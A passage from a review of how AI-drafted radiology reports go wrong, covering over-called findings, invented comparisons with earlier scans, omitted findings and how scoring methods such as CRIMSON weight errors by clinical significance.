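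These percentages leave out the findings that a model missed or denied. A model that reports only a few obvious abnormalities could therefore score well. A language model did the grading. Radiologists reviewed 44 of the minor or major errors it had graded and changed 12 of the grades.

In CT drafts, sizes were mostly missing or wrong. The model NV-Reason-CT described 1,852 findings that had a size in the reference, but it included the size for only 13. The model nnFoundationViT gave most of the sizes but got only 58% right. A reviewer can notice a missing size by reading the draft, but has to repeat the measurement to find a wrong one.

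Part of the gap between chest X-ray and CT exists because findings in chest X-ray reports have fewer details to get wrong. This also partly explains why the chest X-ray models had almost perfect scores for the extent and appearance of a finding.

### Whether working region by region helps

Radiologists examine an image one region at a time, and several groups have tried to make models do the same. Training models to work by region reduced some errors, but the drafts got worse in the one direct test of working by region without that training. The direct tests all used chest X-rays, so their results may not carry over to hands or feet.

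Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, used four copies of the medical model MedGemma. Three each described one part of the chest (left, right or centre), and the fourth combined their text into a report. Without further training, this arrangement did worse than a single copy, scoring 0.106 compared with 0.209 on MIMIC-CXR for agreement with the radiologist's findings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

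The researchers then trained all four copies together, rewarding final reports that matched the radiologist's. For comparison, they gave a single copy the same kind of training without dividing up the chest. The table shows how well each version's reports agreed with the radiologists' on statements about each side. IU X-ray is a smaller public collection that the researchers did not use for training.

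| Statements about | MIMIC-CXR, single copy | MIMIC-CXR, by region | IU X-ray, single copy | IU X-ray, by region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.144 | 0.184 | 0.063 | 0.082 |
| Right | 0.142 | 0.277 | 0.044 | 0.166 |
| Left lung | 0.219 | 0.406 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Right lung | 0.102 | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.168 |

Seven of the eight scores improved, though most remained low. The scores drop both when a draft omits a finding and when it puts one on the wrong side, so they don't measure how often drafts confuse left and right.

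In *CURE*, Messina, Villa and colleagues (2026) trained MedGemma to locate a named region on a chest X-ray, describe it, or both. They compared the resulting model with MAIRA-2, an earlier drafting model, on 300 examples for each of six regions, and used an AI model to check each description against the radiologist's full report. Of CURE's descriptions, 8.8% included an invented abnormality and 17.4% contradicted the report, compared with 26.5% and 33.2% of MAIRA-2's.

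The drop in invented abnormalities came entirely from the collarbones, where the rate was about 60% for MAIRA-2 and 1% for CURE. Across the other four regions, CURE was slightly worse on average, at 12.7% against 9.3%, mainly because it invented abnormalities in 25.7% of its descriptions of the heart's outline, compared with 2.0% for MAIRA-2. Contradictions fell in every region except the heart. Messina and colleagues think MAIRA-2 learned to report an abnormality whenever it described a specific region, because most of its region-level training examples were abnormal. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training by region.

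Describing every region also gives a model more chances to be wrong. When CURE built whole reports from descriptions of 29 regions, the reports contained 75% of the common chest findings in the radiologists' reports, compared with 53% for MAIRA-2's ordinary reports. But only 45% of the findings in CURE's reports appeared in the radiologists' reports, compared with 58% for MAIRA-2. Corbière and colleagues found a similar trade-off in RGRG, a model that writes one sentence per region. Of the ten chest X-ray models they tested on MIMIC-CXR, RGRG had the fourth-highest share of significant findings reported correctly and the third-highest number of unsupported claims.

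Another option is to add information about position to the model's input. Farooq, Taj and colleagues (2026) found in *Localization Lens for Improving Medical Vision-Language Models* that this helped medical models answer questions about images, a narrower task than writing a report.

Some statements, such as "The lungs are clear," also draw on several regions at once. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) tested how well a model could predict passages of a chest X-ray report from different parts of the image. In 99.6% of cases, the full set of regions linked to a passage predicted it better than the best single region. A system that looks at one region at a time therefore needs another step to combine its findings, as the fourth copy does in Baba and colleagues' system.

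## Over-called findings

A report that puts a fracture on the wrong side still describes a real fracture, but many over-called findings match no real abnormality. Studies often use "hallucination" for all over-calls, and also for statements about things no image could show. The table separates four kinds because a reviewer needs different evidence to catch each one.

| Kind of over-call | Example | What the reviewer checks |
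|---|---|---|
| An abnormality that is not there | A breathing tube in a patient who has none | The images |
| A true finding stated as too severe | "Mild" enlargement of a heart of borderline size | The images, with a measurement if possible |
| A possibility stated as fact | "Pneumonia" for a shadow that could also be collapsed lung | The images and the patient's symptoms |
| Text the input could not support | "New since the prior exam" from a system that received one X-ray | What the system received |

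One phrase can contain two errors and so belong in two rows of the table. If the heart is normal and the system had no earlier scan, "stable cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart that has not changed) includes both a false finding and a comparison the system could not have made.

### Common findings written from habit

The tendency that led Merlin to report hysterectomies in men also produces over-calls of common findings, which are harder to spot. The clearest evidence comes from Corbière and colleagues, who ran CT-CHAT, a model that drafts chest CT reports, on 1,549 scans and compared its drafts with the radiologists' reports. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) in 57% of the scans where the radiologist's report mentioned it and in 49% of the others.

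A model that ignored the scans and wrote "atelectasis" in a random half of its drafts would report it at the same rate in patients with and without atelectasis. Only the gap between the two rates can come from the scan, and CT-CHAT's gap is 8 percentage points. If 25 of 100 patients have atelectasis, CT-CHAT would report it in about 14 of them and in 37 of the other 75. Just over a quarter of its atelectasis reports would be right, which is hardly better than picking patients at random. NV-Reason-CT, another CT model, had rates of 47% and 11% on the same scans, so it would report atelectasis in about 20 of the 100 patients and be right in 12.

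CT-CHAT's rates for other common findings were just as close together. They were 65% and 58% for emphysema (lung damage common in smokers) and 64% and 60% for lung nodules.

The model's image encoder may have missed the findings, or the text decoder may have ignored what the encoder picked up. *Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (2026) distinguishes the two by training a separate classifier to predict findings directly from a model's image features, then comparing its predictions with the findings in the written report. It also gives report scores for 18 abnormalities, on a 0-to-1 scale that rewards finding abnormalities and penalises inventing them. CT-CHAT scored 0.22, and a model trained to write reports directly from the same collection of scans scored 0.39.

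A cruder test is to replace the image with a blank one. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026) tested ten chest X-ray models this way. Five reported no abnormalities and five still did, including MedVersa, an open model from Harvard. Yet in the study by Lim and colleagues, MedVersa wrongly reported fluid around the lungs in only 8 of 276 patients without it, so a model that fails on a blank image can still report fairly few false findings on real ones. Passing the test doesn't prove much either, since a model that calls everything normal would pass.

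Lim and colleagues' results also suggest that Lingshu reports some findings out of habit. It reported an enlarged heart in 155 of the 403 patients whose CT showed a heart of normal size, but missed all nine cases of pneumothorax (air around the lung). Habit may not fully explain the false reports of enlarged hearts, because half of the radiographs were taken from front to back, which makes the heart look bigger.

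Messina and colleagues say that current models often link the body region they are describing too strongly with abnormal findings. In one of their examples, MAIRA-2 reported a fracture in a healthy left collarbone. Their method tests the model at intervals during training and then gives it more examples from the regions and datasets where it did worst.

### Severity and certainty

Severity errors often involve neighbouring grades. In example reports from *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays*, several models described borderline cardiomegaly as mild. "Borderline" means the heart may be normal, so this small change adds a diagnosis that later reports may repeat.

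A draft can overstate certainty because the system decides too early whether a disease is present. Some systems first predict which diseases are present, then write the report from those predictions. If the predictions have no "uncertain" category, the draft can't express doubt even when the image is ambiguous. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* with a system that first decides whether the report should mention a finding, then whether the finding is positive, negative or uncertain.

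Radiologists also hedge for reasons that are not in the image. One report in the training data for *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a shadow that may be collapsed or inflamed lung "in the appropriate clinical context". The referring doctor has to supply that context. A model given only the image cannot take into account a cough or fever that might make one explanation more likely.

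A "possible" abnormality with no support is still an over-call, so hedging everything doesn't solve the problem. When Corbière and colleagues added three hedged abnormal statements to each of 200 chest X-ray reports, their method counted 2.3 more errors per report. In Lim and colleagues' study, a 26-year-old man had a large pneumothorax that had squashed the lung beside it. MedGemma reported the pneumothorax but described the squashed lung as a mass or tumour, infection, fluid or consolidation. A referring doctor who took that list seriously might order tests for cancer.

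### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

Radiologists' reports often contain words such as "new", "stable" and "improved", and a model trained on single images learns to put these words into drafts for patients who have no earlier scan.

Kang and colleagues measured how often two versions of MedGemma referred to earlier examinations they had not been given. They trained the first version on chest X-rays and reports alone. The second also received the reason for the examination, the technique and any earlier examinations, so it could learn to make comparisons only when there was an earlier examination. The researchers then tested both versions without this context and counted drafts that contained any of 33 words or phrases, such as "unchanged" or "from prior". These terms appeared in 22.9% of the first version's findings sections and 43.8% of its impressions, compared with 10.7% and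 25.8% for the second version.

Keyword counts like these are probably somewhat too high, since "increased" can describe a dense area of lung as well as a change. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) compared counts from a similar list of 43 word fragments with radiologists' counts in 165 AI-written reports. The two counts agreed for 135 reports. The list gave an average of 0.76 references to earlier exams per report, compared with 0.63 for the radiologists.

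An older remedy is to clean the training reports, as in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022). In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of a model's reports referred to earlier exams that it had not seen. The researchers deleted every sentence with such a reference from the training reports and retrained the model. Invented references fell by 99.8%, but the model's score for getting common chest findings right fell by 4.0%. A model trained this way also can't compare scans when an earlier one exists.

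Invented comparisons also turn up when clinicians read the drafts. Fan and colleagues collected clinicians' notes on drafts for 22 chest X-ray examinations from one hospital in Dalian, China. In 8 of the 22, the draft contained an unsupported comparison with an earlier examination. In a separate review of the same examinations, two physicians compared drafts from the researchers' new system with drafts from a simpler baseline. They found unsupported comparisons in 9 of the new system's drafts and 20 of the baseline's, and unsupported statements about devices or procedures in 7 and 15, respectively.

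These cases show that the problem exists outside the public datasets, but there are too few to establish how common it is. A true rate anywhere from about 20% to 57% would be compatible with 8 out of 22. The cases were also unusual, since 21 of the 22 patients had an abnormality of the chest cavity or the lining of the lungs. Fan and colleagues call the assessments exploratory. Neither was a formal blinded study with reports in random order and a senior radiologist to settle disagreements, and the researchers matched the texts afterwards to identify which system had written each draft. They also warn against comparing the 8 cases directly with the later counts, because the two reviews used different procedures.

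Lim and colleagues found text that a single X-ray could not support in 0.3% to 17.4% of ratings, depending on the model. To recognise such text, a reviewer has to know what the system received. "Unchanged since March" may be correct if the system had the March scan. If it did not, the phrase is a guess, even if the reviewer checks the March scan and finds that it is right. A doctor may ignore a growing nodule wrongly described as "stable" or order tests for an old scar wrongly described as "new".

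### Catching more and inventing more

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a finding whose reports mention it. Specificity is the share of patients without the finding whose reports don't mention it. A model that reports a finding more readily will usually catch more real cases but also report more findings that aren't there.

In Lim and colleagues' results for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), the AI models AIRead and MedGemma found more real effusions than the hospital radiologists but also reported more false ones. CT showed an effusion in 202 patients and none in 276. The radiologists' reports mentioned 87 of the real effusions and 7 that CT did not confirm. AIRead, a commercial model, found 138 real effusions and reported 22 false ones. MedGemma found 145 real effusions, 7 more than AIRead, but reported 69 false ones, 47 more than AIRead. Lingshu did worse than the radiologists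 on both counts, with 43 real effusions and 27 false ones.

Fan and colleagues found the same trade-off within one system. When it could draw on similar past reports, the share of real findings it caught rose from 49.0% to 54.7%, but its false-positive rate also rose from 8.6% to 10.8%. The complete system, which added two more components, did better than the starting system on both measures, catching 51.8% of real findings with a false-positive rate of 8.1%.

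A false-positive rate matters more when the finding is rare. AIRead's false-positive rate for effusion was 8%. The table applies its sensitivity and specificity to a hypothetical clinic where 20 of 1,000 patients have an effusion.

| | Emergency patients in the study | Invented clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an effusion | 202 | 20 |
| Effusions correctly reported | 138 | 14 |
| Patients without an effusion | 276 | 980 |
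| Effusions wrongly reported | 22 | 78 |
| Share of reported effusions that are real | 86% | 15% |

The model's error rates are the same in both columns, but the clinic has so many healthy patients that the 8% the model wrongly flags outnumber all the patients with an effusion. In practice the rates would probably differ, because healthier patients have clearer X-rays and smaller effusions, so the clinic column is only a rough guide.

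The effect also appears with rare findings, even among emergency patients. MedGemma had a specificity of 98.1% for pneumothorax, but only 9 of the 478 patients had one. It reported a pneumothorax in 11 patients and was right about 2. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* also includes evidence that the more often a finding occurred in a model's training data, the more often the model was right when it reported that finding. This is partly because even a guess is right more often when the finding is common.

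False positives also add up within a report because each draft covers many findings. On Fan and colleagues' 22 examinations, the baseline system's false-positive rate was 17% per finding, but 20 of the 22 drafts had at least one false positive.

### When the reference is incomplete

The main objection to using a radiologist's report to identify over-calls is that a finding absent from the report may be real. The radiologist may have missed it or thought it too minor to include.

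Lim and colleagues' study supports this objection. AIRead reported 160 effusions, and CT contradicted only 22 of them. The radiologists' reports mentioned an effusion in just 94 patients. If the researchers had used those reports as the reference, at least 66 of AIRead's effusions would have counted as over-calls, three times as many as with CT. These radiologists wrote very short reports, and some were covering extra shifts during a national doctors' strike, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. When the AI drafts a report on a CT scan, there is often no better test to check it against.

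In one case from Corbière and colleagues, a real finding may have been counted as an error because the reference report omitted it. NV-Reason-CT's draft for an intubated patient mentioned a tube running from the oesophagus into the stomach, and the reference did not. Their method counted this as a significant error, although feeding tubes are common in such patients and the radiologist may have left it out. The method records every decision, so a radiologist can find this one and overrule it.

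Radiologists who reviewed the method's decisions on 60 studies confirmed 93.6% of the errors it counted. But they worked from the two reports, not the scans, so they could not tell whether an "unsupported" finding was real.

The researchers therefore asked how many unsupported findings would have to be excused to change their results. They compared each model with a template, a fixed report that describes a normal scan and is the same for every patient. On three of their four CT collections, no model made fewer significant errors than the template. The best model on each would match it if 3% of the model's unsupported significant findings were excused on the first collection, 43% on the second and 69% on the third. If those findings were real, about half as many would be enough, because missing them would count as errors in the template. The result for the first collection is therefore fragile,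 but overturning the other two would require radiologists to have omitted many real findings.

Another approach leaves unmentioned findings out of the score. Durugöl, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*, do this for abdominal CT, though the models they test classify scans rather than draft reports. They also report results with unmentioned findings counted as absent. Leaving these findings out avoids penalising a model for a real finding that the radiologist did not mention, but it would also hide most invented ones, because radiologists rarely rule out every abnormality that a model might make up.

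Incomplete reference reports don't explain the most extreme results. A radiologist who leaves out atelectasis has usually judged it minor, so a model that relied on the scan should find reported cases far more often than unreported ones. CT-CHAT found them only slightly more often.

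## Missing findings and structures

Reviewers can check an over-called finding against the images, but nothing in a draft shows where a finding is missing. They can confirm that every statement is true and still sign a report that omits the most important finding.

In Lee and colleagues' study, one of MSK-LLaVA's drafts left out a shoulder dislocation, mild osteoarthritis in both shoulders, and surgical anchors in the left upper arm bone. The reference report doesn't mention the anchors either, so a reviewer who only compared the two texts would not have noticed that they were missing.

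### Finding an omission

The best way to search depends on what is missing.

- A missed abnormality is on the images but not in the draft. In the same study, a 63-year-old woman had a calcium deposit in her left shoulder, and none of the seven comparison models reported it. The reviewer has to read the images independently, preferably before reading the draft.
- A structure the draft never mentions may be normal or abnormal. The draft for the invented knee MRI left out a sprained medial collateral ligament, and it would have looked the same if the ligament had been intact. A checklist of structures exposes the gap, and the images show whether it matters.
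- A dropped pertinent negative leaves the referring doctor's question unanswered, even though the patient doesn't have the condition. The reviewer can notice the gap by comparing the draft with the indication, but needs the images to supply the answer.

### What an unmentioned finding means

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Positive, Negative, or Unmentioned*, classify each possible finding in a CT report as present, absent or unmentioned. Negatives such as "no pleural effusion" make up 71% of the statements in the chest CT reports they studied, but radiologists still leave out most absent findings. If a report doesn't mention a finding, the text alone doesn't show whether the radiologist looked and saw nothing, saw something too minor to include, or missed it.

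Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, compared chest X-ray reports with radiologists' later reading of the same images. The reports left out an enlarged heart in 14 of 32 patients who had one (44%), atelectasis in 21 of 55 (38%) and pleural effusion in 16 of 142 (11%). One reason for these omissions is the purpose of the examination. If an intensive care doctor orders an X-ray to check a tube's position, the radiologist may not mention a mildly enlarged heart.

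Of the 195 reports that didn't mention an enlarged heart, only 14 (7%) missed one. Of the 81 that didn't mention pleural effusion, 16 (20%) missed one.

### How models learn to leave findings out

A model trained to reproduce radiologists' reports also learns to omit findings that radiologists omit. At the rate above, reports on 100 patients with enlarged hearts would mention the enlargement in about 56 cases, and training on the other 44 would reward the model for leaving it out.

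Some developers add a later training stage that shows the model two versions of a report and teaches it to prefer one. If the radiologist's report decides which version is better, the version without the finding wins whenever the radiologist left it out. Kobayashi and colleagues instead treat an unmentioned finding as unknown. They write one version with the finding and one without, and use this training penalty:

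penalty = α × (penalty for not preferring "mention" on known positives) + (penalty for not preferring "omit" on all images) − α × (penalty for not preferring "omit" on known positives)

α is the share of all images that show the finding, and known positives are images whose reports mention it. The second term wrongly trains the model to omit the finding even on images that show it, and the third term cancels that effect on average.

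The method needs a good estimate of α. It also assumes that radiologists are equally likely to mention any two cases of the same subtype, e.g. two small effusions on the left, even if one is fainter than the other. That is doubtful if radiologists tend to leave out the faintest cases. In tests on chest X-rays, the method detected more real findings than standard training, including some that the reports had left out.

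Training data can also turn an unmentioned finding into an explicit denial. The language model that prepared Lee and colleagues' training text could label a finding "not mentioned", but the researchers then coded unmentioned findings as negative. In the ankle example described earlier, the original report did not mention a fracture on the left, but the rewritten text included "No acute fracture in the left ankle." The guess is reasonable for one patient, but over many patients it could teach a model to deny fractures that the radiologist never ruled out.

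Lee and colleagues list their use of negatives derived from reports as a limitation of the study. They note that radiologists may leave out surgical hardware, or may describe a joint only after doctors have put it back in place, even when the examination includes earlier radiographs of the dislocation. They did not measure how much these omissions affected their model.

### Knee MRI reports compared with expert readers

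In *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels*, Kooklan (2026) measured how far radiologists' knee MRI reports differ from expert readings. The data were 4,407 knee MRI examinations and their reports from a 2026 Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) challenge. Two musculoskeletal radiologists and an adjudicator had labelled 12 findings in 58 of the examinations. A language model read the reports and recorded whether each finding was present, absent or unmentioned.

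The table gives the results for six of the findings in those 58 knees. Synovitis is inflammation of the joint lining, a Baker's cyst is a fluid-filled swelling behind the knee, and a contusion is a bone bruise.

| Finding | Knees with it, according to the experts | Reported present | Reported absent | Not mentioned | Reported present in knees without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior cruciate ligament tear | 24 | 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 34 |
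| Medial collateral ligament tear | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 of 49 |
| Joint effusion | 35 | 18 | 13 | 4 | 2 of 23 |
| Synovitis | 27 | 11 | 2 | 14 | 3 of 31 |
| Baker's cyst | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 of 46 |
| Contusion | 19 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 15 of 39 |

The reports were reliable on the ligaments. The clearest omission was synovitis, which reports left out in about half of the cases. The main problem with effusion was that reports wrongly ruled it out. Of the 32 reports that ruled out an effusion, 13 were about knees in which the experts saw one. Many reports mentioned contusions that the experts did not label. The language model may have counted descriptions of fluid in the bone marrow as contusions, but Kooklan did not check the report texts.

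Treating an unmentioned finding as absent is safer for some findings than for others. Of the 30 knees whose reports did not mention a Baker's cyst, only one had a cyst, but 14 of the 41 whose reports did not mention synovitis had it.

Kooklan suggests, without testing it, that these patterns reflect why doctors order knee MRI. Doctors usually want to know about the ligaments and menisci after a twisting injury or because of pain, so radiologists nearly always mention those. Synovitis is hard to identify without injected contrast, and radiologists differ on how much fluid counts as an effusion. Of all 4,407 reports, 14% mentioned synovitis and 94% mentioned the medial meniscus.

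The comparison is exploratory because it covers only 58 knees. The challenge released only the final expert labels, so some of the gap may be ordinary disagreement between radiologists. The language model may also have misread some of the reports, which were in at least nine languages.

Combining the report labels with an image model's predictions raised their agreement with the experts' labels from 0.892 to 0.927, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a model trained on the combined labels did no better on the challenge's hidden test, scoring 0.872 compared with 0.877 for one trained on the report labels alone.

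Radiologists, not AI, wrote these reports, but audits often use such reports as the reference. A draft that correctly reported all 35 effusions would be scored as having 17 over-calls against that reference.

### How scores treat silence

Automatic scores need a rule for unmentioned findings. Corbière and colleagues count an abnormality that appears only in the draft as an error. They also count a missing pertinent negative, but not a missing routine normal statement, because hospitals differ in which routine statements they include.

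CRIMSON, a scoring method for chest X-ray reports, compares only abnormal findings, so it can't detect when a draft omits a negative finding. Suppose the reference report for a CT scan for a suspected blood clot is "No pulmonary embolism. Small hiatal hernia." and the draft is just "Small hiatal hernia." A method that compares only abnormal findings would list the hernia for both reports and find no difference. It would catch an invented or missed embolism, but not the omission of "no pulmonary embolism."

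A report that omits every abnormality can still do well on other scores. On one chest CT collection, Corbière and colleagues' fixed normal template reported none of the significant findings, yet it ranked above all ten models on six common automatic scores, probably because normal statements make up so much of a typical report. The template also ranked first on the study's count of significant errors, because the models invented more findings than they correctly reported. It came last on a score that checks reports against a fixed list of conditions, and on the share of real findings reported. An audit that publishes an error count should therefore publish that share too.

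Li and colleagues point out that common scores penalise a false denial no more than silence about the same finding. Three earlier CT systems made 33 to 64 false denials per 100 reports and reported only 11% to 25% of the abnormal findings in the reference reports. Li and colleagues' own system estimates how likely a radiologist's report is to give a finding as present, give it as absent or leave it out. If the finding is not likely enough to report as present, the system writes "no nodule", for example, only when

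P(absent) > λ × P(present) + κ × P(unmentioned)

The weight λ sets the extra penalty for a false denial, and κ sets the penalty for an unnecessary negative. With invented weights of 5 and 0.2, and probabilities of 60% absent, 10% present and 30% unmentioned, the right-hand side is 0.56. This is below the 0.60 probability of absence, so the system writes "no nodule". If the chance of a nodule rises to 15% and the chance of no mention falls to 25%, the right-hand side is 0.80 and the system leaves nodules out. The system made the fewest false denials of those compared. However, when it leaves nodules out, the reviewer has no "no nodule" line to check, so a checklist becomes more important.

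Changing how unmentioned findings are treated can also make a model look better than it is. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) examines a setup in which one model describes an X-ray and another uses the description to check sentences from a report. If the checkers used in training and testing treat unmentioned findings differently, part of the measured improvement comes from the checkers rather than from better image reading.

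*RadRef* (2026) scores a report without a reference report, by comparing it with estimates, made from the image, of which findings are present. In one example, the radiologist's report mentioned a possible pleural effusion, which the estimates supported. MAIRA-2's draft omitted the effusion and added a widening of the central chest, which the estimates did not support. The radiologist's report scored +0.20 and the draft +0.04. This method can catch findings that the radiologist also omitted, but only if the image estimates detect them.

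### Structured templates

A structured template has a field for each structure, so an omission can show up as an empty field. The strongest result for this approach comes from bone-density (DEXA) scans. AuntMinnie's *AI system cuts DEXA turnaround time, improves reports* describes a 2026 study, led from Thomas Jefferson University Hospital, that checked AI drafts and manual reports against the scan images, using 100 cases per site. At community sites, 100% of the AI drafts were complete, compared with 45% of the manual reports. At academic sites, the two were equally complete, so the benefit depended on how much the manual reports left out.

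The result is weak evidence about drafts from vision-language models. The DEXA system uses text-recognition software to read measurements already printed on the images, then fills in the report by fixed rules. Every DEXA report needs the same short list of numbers, so software can easily check that none are missing. No such list exists for a knee MRI, and a model has to find a meniscal tear in the images before it can report one.

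A template also covers only what its designers included. The RSNA challenge's 12 findings would make a useful checklist for a knee MRI, but they don't include posterior cruciate ligament tears.

The greater risk is a field filled with normal text by default. If a template starts with "Medial collateral ligament: intact" and neither the model nor the radiologist changes it, a sprain that would otherwise have gone unmentioned is wrongly reported as an intact ligament. On abdominal CT, Corbière and colleagues' normal template had 5.34 significant errors per report, almost the same as the 5.40 for an empty report, even though a referring doctor would not mistake an empty report for a normal scan.

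If fields start blank, omissions stay visible. A separate "not assessed" option would also help by distinguishing structures that nobody could evaluate from normal ones. Corbière and colleagues' scoring method ignores statements that a structure could not be properly evaluated, so a draft gets no credit for including them.

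## Deciding which errors are clinically significant

The draft for the invented knee MRI had four or five errors, but some would matter more to the patient than others. Leaving out the low-grade sprain of the medial collateral ligament might change nothing, because such sprains usually heal without surgery, but putting the meniscal tear on the wrong side of the joint could change the operation.

### The test reviewers apply

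Most schemes use some version of the same test, whether the error would change what the doctor does next. Corbière and colleagues, for example, asked their radiologists whether each error would change the patient's management or follow-up. To answer, a reviewer can compare what the referring doctor would do after reading the draft with what they would do after reading the reference.

Errors of the same type can differ in clinical significance. *ReEvalMed* gives a significant and an insignificant example for each of 12 aspects of a report. Reporting a 3 cm lung mass as 8 cm is significant, but reporting the tip of a breathing tube as 0.9 cm instead of 1 cm above the point where the windpipe divides is not. Describing a mass with spiky margins as "a round, smooth mass" is significant because the shape of the margin helps doctors judge whether a mass is cancer. Describing severe enlargement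 of the heart as "moderate-to-severe" is insignificant.

RADPEER marks an error as clinically significant with one letter, a "b" after the score. According to the *ACR RADPEER Committee White Paper with 2016 Updates* (2017), it was then the leading peer review method in the United States, with more than 18,000 participating radiologists. The letter doesn't show how urgent the error was or why the reviewer thought it mattered, so a missed meniscal tear and a misread skin fold that led to a newborn's chest tube both score 3b.

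### Urgency tiers

Instead of two letters, Corbière and colleagues use four tiers adapted from the American College of Radiology's categories for findings that call for action.

| Tier | What the finding calls for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Telling the doctor within minutes | Tear in the wall of the aorta, breathing tube in the oesophagus |
| Urgent | Attention within hours or days | Abscess, new suspicious mass |
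| Notable | Follow-up, further tests or treatment | Lung nodule of 6 mm or more on CT, enlarged heart |
| Routine | Nothing further | Ordinary wear in the spine, simple kidney cyst, joint replacement |

The line between notable and routine matters most for an error count, because only errors above it count as significant. Some of the rules for drawing it are debatable. A surgically removed organ is notable even if the operation was long ago, so Merlin's invented hysterectomies counted as significant errors. An old or healed fracture can be rated no higher than notable.

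When a finding appears in both reports, the researchers also grade differences in its details. A difference is major if it would change management and minor if the draft is partly right, and minor differences do not count as errors. Leaving out which bone is broken is major, but leaving out the number of a broken rib is minor. Calling a healed fracture acute is major, and so is writing "possible rib fracture" for a definite one. Leaving out "mild" is minor, but leaving out "severe" is major.

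The main result is the number of significant errors in the draft:

significant errors = sum over all errors e of [tier(e) is critical, urgent or notable]

The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. When an error involves a finding in the reference, tier(e) is the higher of that finding's tier and the tier of whatever the draft has in its place. For example, if the draft has "no pulmonary oedema" for a patient with moderate oedema (fluid in the lungs), the error is urgent because moderate oedema is urgent, even though a normal statement is routine. For an invented finding, tier(e) is the tier of that finding.

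The table applies the formula to the knee MRI. The tiers are assumptions based on the definitions above.

| Error in the draft | Assumed tier | Significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Meniscal tear on the wrong side | Notable | 1 or 2 |
| Partial tear of a normal anterior cruciate ligament | Notable | 1 |
| Full-thickness cartilage defect described as preserved cartilage | Notable | 1 |
| Low-grade sprain of the medial collateral ligament left out | Routine | 0 |

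The draft therefore has three or four significant errors, because the matching rules count the meniscus error once or twice depending on how the radiologist wrote the reference. If the reference describes the lateral meniscus as normal, the draft contradicts it and also misses the medial tear, which makes two errors. If the reference doesn't mention the lateral meniscus, the rules match the two tears to each other and count one location error. The tier of the sprain is also debatable. A reviewer who thinks the patient needs a brace would call it notable, which would make every error in the draft significant.

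The formula weights all significant errors equally, so a missed aortic tear and a missed 7 mm gallbladder polyp each add 1 to the count. Corbière and colleagues also report the share of critical and urgent findings that a draft gets right, which distinguishes between these two errors.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

CRIMSON, the scoring method for chest X-ray reports by Baharoon and colleagues, weights each finding by its urgency and its effect on the patient's management. An urgent finding has a weight of 1, a non-urgent finding that changes management has 0.5, and one that is worth recording but doesn't change management has 0.25. Findings expected at the patient's age have a weight of 0.

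If the draft includes a real finding but gets a detail wrong, a language model labels the detail error as significant, with a penalty of 0.5, or negligible, with a penalty of 0. Naming the wrong lung is significant, while confusing two positions within the same lobe is negligible. The credit for the finding is then

credit = weight × weight / (weight + penalties)

and the score for the whole draft is

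score = (total credit − total weight of invented findings) / total weight of the reference findings

A perfect draft scores 1, and one that is no more useful than a template describing a normal examination scores 0. The researchers rescale negative scores so they never fall below −1.

CRIMSON's arithmetic also works for knees, though it is not designed for them. Suppose the meniscal tear and the cartilage defect each have a weight of 0.5, and the sprain and the small effusion 0.25 each, for a total of 1.5. The draft gets full credit of 0.25 for the effusion and, if the wrong meniscus counts as one location error, half credit of 0.25 for the meniscal tear. The invented ligament tear has a weight of 0.5, which cancels both credits. The score is 0, so by this measure the draft is no more useful to the surgeon than a report of a normal knee. If the wrong meniscus counts as two errors, the score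 is about −0.43.

The penalty for a wrong detail can be smaller for an urgent finding than for a less urgent one. A nodule reported in the wrong lung loses half its credit, but a tension pneumothorax reported on the wrong side loses only a third, even though the error might lead a doctor to put a chest tube into the healthy side.

The two methods also treat nodule sizes differently and can disagree about the same error. In CRIMSON, a size error is significant if it exceeds 2 mm for a nodule smaller than 6 mm, or 4 mm for a larger one. Corbière and colleagues count a size error as significant if the reported and correct sizes fall on different sides of a threshold for follow-up, such as 6 or 8 mm, or if they differ by more than 20% and at least 2 mm.

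| Size in the reference | Size in the draft | CRIMSON | Corbière and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 7 mm | Negligible, as the difference does not exceed 2 mm | Significant, as 6 mm lies between the two sizes |
| 10 mm | 13 mm | Negligible, as the difference does not exceed 4 mm | Significant, at 30% |
| 25 mm | 30 mm | Significant, at 5 mm | Not an error, at exactly 20% |

Reporting the 5 mm nodule as 7 mm is the most worrying of the three errors for a scoring method to count as insignificant, because it could send the patient for unnecessary scans.

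Baharoon and colleagues tested CRIMSON on 30 scenarios in which three chest radiologists had agreed on how to rank several reports. CRIMSON ranked the reports correctly in all 30, and the best of the eight older scores did so in 10. But the same team devised the scenarios and the scoring method, so this result is weak evidence that its weights are right.

### What radiologists marked as significant in CT reports

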